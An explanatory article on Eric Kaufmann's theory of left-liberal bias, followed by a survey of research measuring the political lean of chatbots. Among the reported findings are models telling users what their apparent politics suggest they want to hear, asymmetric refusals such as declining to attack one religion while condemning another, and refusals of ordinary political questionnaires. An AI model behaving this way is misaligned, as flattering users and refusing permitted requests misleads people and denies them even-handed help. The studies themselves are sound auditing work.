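# Eric Kaufmann on left-liberal bias in ChatGPT and other language models

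## Who is Eric Kaufmann, and what does he mean by left-liberal bias?

Eric Kaufmann is a Canadian political scientist and conservative writer who holds a chair in politics at the University of Buckingham, a small private university in England. He writes on national identity, immigration, religious demography and the culture-war disputes over race, gender and speech. His comments on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, are part of a longer argument about the politics of universities, newspapers and large employers. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. "Left-liberal" here means left of centre on social and cultural questions.

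Kaufmann earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics, taught at Southampton, and moved in 2003 to Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, where he became a full professor in 2011, according to his staff page, the University of Buckingham's *Professor Eric Kaufmann*. He left for Buckingham in October 2023. In The Critic's *From monoculture to counterculture*, he cited Birkbeck's shaky finances and five years of hostility from radical staff and students, including an open letter calling for his dismissal and formal complaints that led to internal investigations. He also feared that activists in a newly merged department would use its ethics committee to block his research, though he acknowledged that most colleagues had stayed civil and that the heads of the college were pragmatic. He writes about elite institutions and has a personal quarrel with one of them. At Buckingham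 he directs the Centre for Heterodox Social Science and runs an open online course on "woke", a contested and usually critical word for progressive identity politics.

His best-known book before the move was *Whiteshift* (2018), about how ethnic change drives populist politics in the West. In it he argued that white majorities should have as much right as minorities to protect their identity. A sociological critique, Discover Society's *The Legitimation of Racial Resentment* (2018), objected that he limited racism to irrational hatred, a definition under which even a self-interested defence of slavery might not count as racist.

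The book that matters most for Kaufmann's view of chatbots was published in the United States in May 2024 as *The Third Awokening* and in Britain on 4 July 2024 as *Taboo* (Swift Press). These are editions of one work. Kaufmann's *Creating a Post-woke Society* opens with a passage from the American edition, and a British reviewer quoted the same passage from the introduction to *Taboo*, with only the title and a few small details of wording changed.

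### Cultural socialism and sacred identities

The book's main term is cultural socialism. Kaufmann describes cultural socialists as wanting to even out esteem and power between identity groups, much as economic socialists want to even out wealth. In *The Liberal Answer to Cancel Culture*, he called cultural socialism "geared toward engineering equal outcomes and emotional harm protection" for groups historically disadvantaged over race, gender or sexuality. He contrasts it with cultural liberalism, which he described in the Independent Women interview *Eric Kaufmann on the Power of Bureaucracy* (2022) as the classical liberal attachment to free speech, due process, equal treatment and scientific reason.

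His stock example for equal outcomes is President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 speech at Howard University, a historically black university in Washington. Johnson asked for "equality as a fact and equality as a result", a line that Quillette's review *Totems and Taboos* (2024) quotes from the book. In *Toward a Liberal Post-Liberalism*, Kaufmann argued that Johnson had moved from equality of opportunity to equality of results while keeping the liberal label. For protection from harm, he cites a survey question on whether publishers should drop the novelist J. K. Rowling, whose views on transgender issues have drawn protests. Among Britons aged 18 to 25, 30% said yes and 33% no, compared with 3% and 85% among those over 65.

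Kaufmann defines "woke" more narrowly than most people do, as "the sacralisation of historically marginalised race, gender and sexual identity groups". Unlike an ordinary norm against racism, a taboo has no degrees and can't give way to other goods. Kaufmann holds that a taboo took hold in American polite society around 1965, then spread from race to women, to gay people and, most recently, to transgender people. He borrows an illustration from the economist Paul Krugman, who recalled that owners of expensive Long Island homes repainted their black coachman figurines white within one summer. The anecdote is good evidence that manners changed fast but weaker evidence that race had become sacred, since owners who had merely come to find the figurines insulting would also have repainted them. Kaufmann accepts that a good society pays some attention to equal outcomes and minority protection,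 but he wants the taboo reduced to a "proportionate norm".

His claim about institutions follows from this. In a passage that Quillette quotes, he writes of a "routinised egalitarian-liberal bias in elite workplaces", and he names technology firms, along with law, medicine and corporate finance, among the places that are moving left. Left-liberal bias in his sense therefore mostly means regularly putting equal outcomes and protection from offence ahead of free speech and equal treatment when these values conflict. A preference for higher taxes would not count, since Kaufmann calls himself "somewhat agnostic" on economic policy and treats it as largely technical. He thinks an unbiased public body should be neutral or, where it has to teach something, as in a history curriculum, balanced.

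The idea of ranking also shapes how he measures opinion. In *The Politics of the Culture Wars in Contemporary Britain*, Kaufmann (2022) reported a YouGov survey of just over 1,800 British adults. He designed it around forced choices because, he argued, most people value both free speech and the protection of minorities but differ over which should yield. When asked whether political correctness had gone too far, 66% agreed and 16% disagreed. When the question gave a reason on each side (it protects against discrimination, it stifles free speech), 48% were against political correctness and 33% were in favour. Opposition fell by 18 points because the wording changed, not people's politics, so inferring a political lean from a questionnaire requires caution.

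The word "left" is open to dispute here. The reviewer in Quillette, who admired the book, complained that it largely evades the many socialists and social democrats who dislike progressive overreach on race and gender as much as conservatives do. Kaufmann had addressed part of this objection two years earlier, when he conceded that identity-based speech rules were no part of Marxist thinking. But he found that where people placed themselves between left and right predicted their attitudes better than anything else he measured: the far left favoured political correctness by 73% to 20% and the moderate left by 55% to 33%, while centrists opposed it by 49% to 20%. His figures also give the objection some support, because the label fits the young left much better than the old. In the same British data, left-wingers over 55 had only a 17% chance of backing the dismissal of living people for their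 speech, close to the figure for conservatives of their age.

Venning (2024) makes a more serious criticism in *Weekend Reading*, a review for a British higher education think tank, that Kaufmann is "hazy about the mechanisms" by which a set of ideas from the 1960s came to govern so many institutions, with universities, media, celebrities and schools all somehow involved. Kaufmann does have an explanation, though he did not write it as a reply to Venning. He argues that radical ideas stayed in universities and artistic circles for decades until social media and click-driven journalism carried them into the mainstream in the mid-2010s, after which schools and employers taught them to the young. His evidence is that young people's political views correlate with the media they consume and not with how their parents raised them. But people also choose media that suit their existing views, so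 the correlation does not show which came first. Randall, in *Should Liberals Side With Conservatives against Woke?*, contrasts Kaufmann's emphasis on liberal emotion with the explanations of two other critics of woke, Christopher Rufo, who blames Marxist activists, and Richard Hanania, who blames civil rights law.

Kaufmann wants elected governments to enforce neutrality, a remedy that has met resistance on his own side. ConservativeHome's reviewer of his book *Taboo* answered that free societies can correct themselves without such compulsion. Kaufmann thinks they often cannot, because prestige protects elite universities from competitors, and large numbers of users protect social media platforms and search engines. In such cases, he writes, "only regulation by the state can check progressive bias".

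### Counting slanted words in the news

Before chatbots were a political subject, Kaufmann helped to measure slant in news media with David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand who later ran political tests on chatbots. In *The Increasing Frequency of Terms Denoting Political Extremism*, Rozado and Kaufmann (2022) examined more than 30 million news and opinion articles published from 1970 to 2019 by 54 outlets, 44 American and 10 British. Only *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had enough material online to go back to the 1970s, so the main comparison starts in 2000.

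For each outlet and year, a program counted how often a term appeared and divided by the total number of words the outlet had published, so that larger outlets would not score higher just for their size. The study excluded years with fewer than a million words from an outlet. It used matching pairs of terms, such as "far-right" and "far-left", and outside ratings to sort the outlets into left, centre and right. Dividing the average frequency of the far-right terms by that of the far-left terms gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means that an outlet writes more about right-wing extremism than left-wing extremism. The American ratios below come from the study (the last one is inverted so that all read the same way), and the British ones come from a summary by Kaufmann (2022) for the website UnHerd.

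| Leaning of outlets | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.38 | 5.6 |
| Centre | 3.33 | about 3 |
| Right | 0.64 | 2.1 |

Even right-leaning British papers used far-right terms about twice as often as far-left ones. The growth in far-right terms also began before Donald Trump entered politics. Between 2008 and 2014, their use rose by 243% in *The New York Times* and 359% in *The Washington Post*, while the use of far-left terms did not grow. Far-left terms rose steeply in both papers from 2014 to 2019, but they started from such a low base that far-right terms were still three to four times as common in 2019.

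A ratio of 4 would be accurate if there were four times as much far-right as far-left activity to report, so the ratio does not measure the size of a newspaper's bias. Rozado and Kaufmann acknowledge that their counts could reflect a real rise in extremism, left-leaning newsrooms choosing harsher adjectives for opponents, or a commercial incentive to provoke readers into sharing, and that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gap between outlets is more informative. Left- and right-leaning American papers were covering the same country in the same years, yet their ratios differ almost sevenfold, so the choice of words or stories must depend heavily on the publisher. The counts cannot show which group is closer to the truth. They also cover only matched pairs of terms, so if right-wing outlets have more insults for the far left that lack a far-right equivalent, the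 counts will miss them.

The study is about newspapers and contains nothing on chatbots. According to its statement of contributions, Rozado was responsible for the method, software and analysis, while Kaufmann shared in the conception and writing. In his own work, Kaufmann charted the use of "racism" and "sexism" in Google's collection of digitised books and found surges in the late 1960s, around 1990 and in the late 2010s. These are the three "awokenings" that the title of his book's American edition refers to.

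### How a chatbot is made, and where a lean could enter

Language models also learn from news articles. Some of the articles Rozado and Kaufmann studied came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI also used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Training starts with a network whose internal numbers are random. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in the manner in which it starts. If the text opens like a socialist pamphlet or a conservative sermon, the model will tend to continue it in the same vein. The choice of training text can introduce a lean at this stage, through which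 sites the developers collect, what they filter out as toxic or low in quality, and how often each view appears in what remains. Because a base model has no single settled voice, its lean lies in which continuations it is most likely to produce.

Fine-tuning shapes how a chatbot answers. Usually, people first write examples of good answers, and the developers train the base model to imitate them. Raters then compare several replies to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences and adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Some companies now have a language model do much of the rating from a list of written principles. Politics can enter through the raters' own opinions or the guidelines on what counts as harmful, even if nobody intends it. If raters mark down jokes about women slightly more reliably than jokes about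 men, the chatbot may learn to refuse jokes about women but write jokes about men, which is called an asymmetric refusal. After training, the company can still add standing instructions that the user never sees, or filters that block certain requests.

The stage of training at which a model picks up a political lean matters to Kaufmann's larger theory. A lean that comes from web text would largely reflect who writes online and what they write, whatever the politics of the company that collected the text. A lean that comes from fine-tuning would reflect decisions by the company and the people it pays to rate answers, which is much closer to his picture of elite workplaces enforcing an orthodoxy. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the finished chatbot's answers alone. They need to compare the base model with its fine-tuned version, and companies often don't release the base model.

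## What does Kaufmann say about ChatGPT, and what examples does he give?

A search found no article, interview or book passage in which Kaufmann discusses ChatGPT or any other language model, so there are no examples of his, or replies from critics, to report. *Academic Articles*, his own list of his papers up to August 2023, includes none about AI. His author pages at Policy Exchange, a British think tank, and The Spectator, a magazine, both titled *Eric Kaufmann*, list nothing on the subject either. These lists leave out most of his journalism, so he may have written about chatbots elsewhere.

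Other people's work on the subject is easy to mistake for Kaufmann's. A week after ChatGPT's release, Lownie (2022) reported in UnHerd, a website Kaufmann often writes for, that the chatbot's answers to political orientation tests "broadly corresponded to a Left-liberal worldview". The tests were David Rozado's. Rozado also wrote about AI bias for UnHerd, and the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank where Kaufmann is an adjunct fellow, republished the opening of that article. Kaufmann and Rozado had worked together on the study of newspapers, but Rozado's conclusions about chatbots are his own. Aaron R. Kaufman of NYU Abu Dhabi, whose research on the partisan preferences of language models featured in a seminar at Nuffield College, Oxford, is a different person.

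Kaufmann's general argument about technology firms and state regulation comes close to the subject, but to apply it to ChatGPT, he would have to show that its answers regularly lean left-liberal in his sense and that OpenAI's decisions are mainly responsible. To justify regulation, he would also have to argue that users can't simply leave. People stay on social media platforms because their friends and audiences are there, whereas someone who dislikes one chatbot's politics can ask another the same question.

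### What a pair of prompts could show

The first of those steps is the easiest to test, using paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the group, person or party named. In the earlier joke example, which is invented and not Kaufmann's, ChatGPT refuses a user's request for a joke about women but writes one about men in a new conversation. This shows that ChatGPT treated two matching requests differently on one occasion. It looks like the kind of bias Kaufmann describes, because the group protected from offence is the one he would call historically marginalised.

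It could also be chance. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get either a refusal or a joke. If ChatGPT refused 30% of such requests regardless of sex, asking once for a joke about each sex would produce a refusal for women and a joke about men 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), and the reverse just as often. Someone who tried several pairs and posted only the most striking one would almost certainly have an example.

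Repeating the requests deals with this. Suppose the chatbot refused 14 of 20 requests for jokes about women and 4 of 20 about men. If the underlying refusal rates were equal, a gap that wide in either direction would turn up in fewer than one in 200 such trials, so chance would be a poor explanation. But the result would apply only to that wording. "Tell me a joke about women" may resemble the opening of a sexist joke more than "Write a gentle joke about women for my wife's birthday" does, and the gap might shrink or vanish with the second request and its counterpart about men.

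The result would also apply only to the version tested, because OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reported refusals from GPT-4 when it was given the 62 questions that an earlier paper had used to argue that ChatGPT expresses liberal opinions. An example without a model version and a date is therefore hard to check, and a failure to reproduce it later doesn't show that it was false.

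Even if the gap persisted after the prompts were reworded, it would be evidence only about how the chatbot handles jokes about men and women. Showing a general political lean would take many pairs of prompts, covering race, religion, sexuality and political parties, chosen before anyone sees the answers. It also helps to include pairs with no political content, such as jokes about plumbers and electricians. If the chatbot treats those just as unevenly, some of the difference between men and women may come from quirks of wording unrelated to politics.

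## Do tests of language models find the lean that Kaufmann describes?

Most tests of chatbots since 2023 have found a lean to the left, though its size depends heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the questions. Far more of the evidence is about parties and policies than about how chatbots treat race, sex and religion, which is Kaufmann's main concern.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

In *Danger in the Machine*, a Manhattan Institute brief, Rozado (2023) put the questions from 15 political orientation tests to the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT and entered its replies into the online forms. Fourteen tests classified the answers as left-leaning and one classified them as moderate. The answers were against the death penalty and in favour of a minimum wage, higher taxes on the wealthy and more immigration. They also included the statement that white people benefit from privilege. When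 Rozado asked ChatGPT about its own politics, it usually replied that it had none.

The same brief comes closer to Kaufmann's subject when it tests OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate model that flags hateful text so that an application can block it. Rozado put 356 unflattering adjectives into 19 sentence templates and ran the resulting 6,764 sentences for dozens of groups, in effect creating a very large set of paired prompts. The filter gave higher hate scores to sentences about women than to otherwise identical sentences about men. Sentences about disabled, black and gay people ranked near the top, and those about Muslims ranked far above those about Christians.

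The ranking did not always match how disadvantaged a group is. White people ranked slightly above Native Americans, and the filter gave little protection to the elderly or the poor. Liberals scored higher than conservatives, although few people regard liberals as a disadvantaged group. The gaps were also modest compared with the overall spread of scores. Sex accounted for about 8% of the variation in the comparison of women and men, and party labels accounted for about 2% in the comparison of Democrats and Republicans.

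Later in 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised a different paper, in which University of East Anglia researchers had reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they explained that the paper had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use, with a prompt that required one of four degrees of agreement and allowed no explanation. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 questions directly to ChatGPT, GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 and answered only five outright. GPT-3.5, the model in the free version, refused 33 and answered 24. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both models gave one about 80% of the time.

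Forced-choice tests can mislead because they rule out the answer most users would have received. Suppose one chatbot volunteers that the death penalty is wrong, while another sets out both sides and picks "disagree" only when forced to choose. Both get the same score on a questionnaire, but only the first would nudge someone who simply asked about the death penalty toward its view. The choice can also depend on trivial details. The East Anglia prompt asked for the average Democrat's view and then the average Republican's. When another critic, Colin Fraser, reversed the order, the model's own "opinions" matched the Republican ones most of the time.

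Rozado had at least tested ChatGPT itself, but his 15 questionnaires also recorded choices that few users would ask a chatbot to make.

### Tests with open-ended answers

His later work largely answered this objection. In *The Politics of AI*, a report for the British think tank Centre for Policy Studies, Rozado (2024) examined 24 models' open-ended answers on British and European politics. All but one leaned left in almost every category of question. The exception was a model designed to be right of centre.

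In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) applied four methods to 20 chatbots. He asked each chatbot for 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics, and for 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

His first method compared the chatbots' vocabulary with that of the US Congress. From remarks made between 2010 and 2022, he took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used unusually often, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans did, such as "balanced budget". He then measured how far the phrase frequencies in a chatbot's text were from each party's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The score was:

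JSD(chatbot, Democrats) − JSD(chatbot, Republicans)

All 20 chatbots scored below zero, which means their wording was closer to the Democrats'. As a check, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets the same way and found a correlation of 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' politics. That shows the measure can rank texts from left to right, but not that zero is neutral. Rozado conceded that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English, in which case an apolitical writer would also score below zero.

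For the next two methods, another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and the texts about public figures as positive, neutral or negative. All 20 chatbots gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, and they tended to write more positively about left-of-centre figures. These results depend on where GPT-4o mini places the centre. The last method used three orientation tests, each run ten times per model, and the chatbots again scored left of centre on average.

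Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, as Harrison reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. This partial agreement between the parties makes it less likely that the ratings reflected the raters' politics more than the models' answers.

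### How the models differ

The tests agree much less about individual models. In Rozado's combined ranking, xAI's Grok was the second least biased of the 20 chatbots, and two versions of Google's Gemini were the most biased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted and xAI's as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In a rerun with models released by late summer 2025, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Grok was the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. The companies had changed their models between some of these tests, but the methods also measure different things, so a single ranking of models by bias would be misleading.

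Two questionnaires can give different results for the same model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots in 2025 and found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on economic and social questions. But a Pew Research Center quiz still classified Grok as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused to answer either questionnaire, even when the researchers asked repeatedly.

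In June 2026 *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder reported the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A month earlier, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, had tested many of the same models for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their even-handedness score is the share of paired requests from opposing political sides that a model treats alike, by helping with both or declining both. They also had models choose between US policy proposals and placed the results on a scale built from simulated preferences of American politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

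| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (*Post*) | Even-handedness (Phan and colleagues) | Policy scale (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | none reported |
| Claude Opus (4.8 in the *Post*'s test, 4.7 in the other) | 43% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | none, because it almost always refused close choices |

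GPT-5.5 had the most one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test and one of the best even-handedness scores. These results are compatible because the *Post* measured what a chatbot argues when asked a political question, while even-handedness scores measure whether it will help a user who has already taken a side. Grok was on the Republican side of the policy scale, yet its one-sided answers leaned left more often than right. On trans rights, it took only a right-leaning position, which matched the public stance of xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

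Forced-choice questions can also hide a left-leaning tendency. The right-wing platform Gab built its chatbot Arya to be conservative, and in the Brookings test Arya landed in the most conservative category of Pew's quiz. But in the *Post*'s test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, but it may also be easier to train a model to pick conservative options than to change how it argues at length.

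A chatbot's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 Pew survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", but rose only to 85–93% when the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat. On a smaller set of questions, the models were asked to guess which answer the user wanted to hear, and with no introduction they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models therefore do lean left for an anonymous user, but a conservative who mentions their politics may get different answers.

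Models can also lean differently on concrete decisions than on general questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the questions from actual Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83–94% of referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than a left-wing programme.

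The most recent study, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), ran the Political Compass Test on eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. It used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. On average, most models were left-wing on economics and libertarian on social questions, but the language, instructions and answer format all changed the results considerably.

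### Race, sex and religion

Few of these results bear directly on the taboo that Kaufmann describes. Rozado's filter test does, but it is nearly four years old and did not cover the chatbot itself. Phan and colleagues built a newer test from 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, including Islam and Christianity, femininity and masculinity, and Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter. They asked each model to praise and to attack both subjects in a pair, and a judge model scored how well the tone and framing matched. GPT-5.5 scored 38%.

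In the main example, GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique that repeatedly distinguished the religion from its extremists. It then gave Christianity a ten-point condemnation with a short caveat near the end. This is close to the kind of asymmetric refusal that Kaufmann's theory would predict. The 38% is weaker evidence, because the score measures unequal treatment without showing which side benefits. The list of pairs also mixes identity with ordinary politics (Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan) and with shops and restaurants (Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel). Some pairs are poor matches. Affirmative action is a policy and meritocracy is an ideal, so a fair writer might well treat them differently.

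Other findings point the opposite way. Phan and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a small Alibaba model, choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. Before they retrained it, its choices implied a much lower value for the lives of every non-white group than for white lives. They also cite Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, who found that language models were more likely to classify an incident as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim rather than Christian. The models were also more likely to do so when the perpetrator was right-wing rather than left-wing, so a model can disfavour conservatives and Muslims in the same test.

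### Where the lean comes from

Rozado's 2025 study included six base models as well as the 20 chatbots. All six had a lower combined bias score than the least biased chatbot. They leaned very mildly left on three of his measures and scored near the centre on the orientation tests. Some of the lean therefore seems to come from the training text, with fine-tuning adding more. But base models often ramble or ignore the question, which could hide a stronger lean, so Rozado allowed that fine-tuning might be neutral and that the difference might come from how the lean was measured.

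He also cautioned that a lean from fine-tuning would not prove intent, since raters may, for instance, be guessing what their employer wants. Unintended bias of this kind would still fit Kaufmann's picture of elite workplaces, which doesn't require a conspiracy. It would fit less well if the raters were contractors with little connection to the company's culture.

Developers can change a model's politics on purpose. For his 2023 brief, Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer ones. The resulting model, which he called RightWingGPT, scored right of centre on tests that were not used in its training. The computing cost less than $300. Grok is a commercial example. According to Brookings, in July 2025 it told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised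 a fix, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

There is broader evidence that a model's origin matters. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, argued that models share the outlook of those who build them. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, summarises the finding as showing that models tend to adopt the perspectives of both the companies and the countries behind them. The finding does not explain why this happens. A Chinese model could differ from an American one because its developers made different choices, or because they trained it on more Chinese text.

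Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models that anyone can download. Company decisions could explain the gap, but so could differences in size or training data.

### Are the left-leaning answers simply accurate?

Some answers that a test labels left-leaning may just be correct. The Decoder makes this objection to the *Post*'s test, noting that right-leaning positions on some of its topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Phan and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Suyash Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If so, a company could produce some of the lean by trying to make its chatbot more accurate.

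Rozado replies that a chatbot should say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence settles the matter, but should not take sides on questions of value such as abortion or the death penalty, which evidence can't settle. Several of the one-sided answers in the *Post*'s test were on questions of value. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy, and both it and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have favoured for decades. Facts are relevant to these questions (whether executions deter murder, for example), but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the policy. Accuracy is an even weaker defence of the 2023 filter, since changing an insult's target from women to men does not make it more accurate.

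The distinction is harder to apply when a question mixes the two. Too much neutrality can also be absurd. Hall recalls that when Gemini was asked in February 2024 whether Musk's posting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more, it did not pick either.

### Neutrality since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models' political bias in 2025. OpenAI's test scores answers for five kinds of bias, and Anthropic's is the paired-request test that Phan and colleagues reused. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, objects that both companies use their own models to rate the answers, and that ratings by models often differ from how Americans see the same answers. Anthropic also gives Claude standing instructions about even-handedness on its website. When Phan and colleagues added them to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for balanced framing rose from 39% to 51%,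 but its score for helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%. President Trump's 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order addresses identity more directly than most of the research does, listing unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the ideas it treats as ideological bias. When Hall wrote about the policy in late 2025, the administration had not yet explained how to measure such bias.
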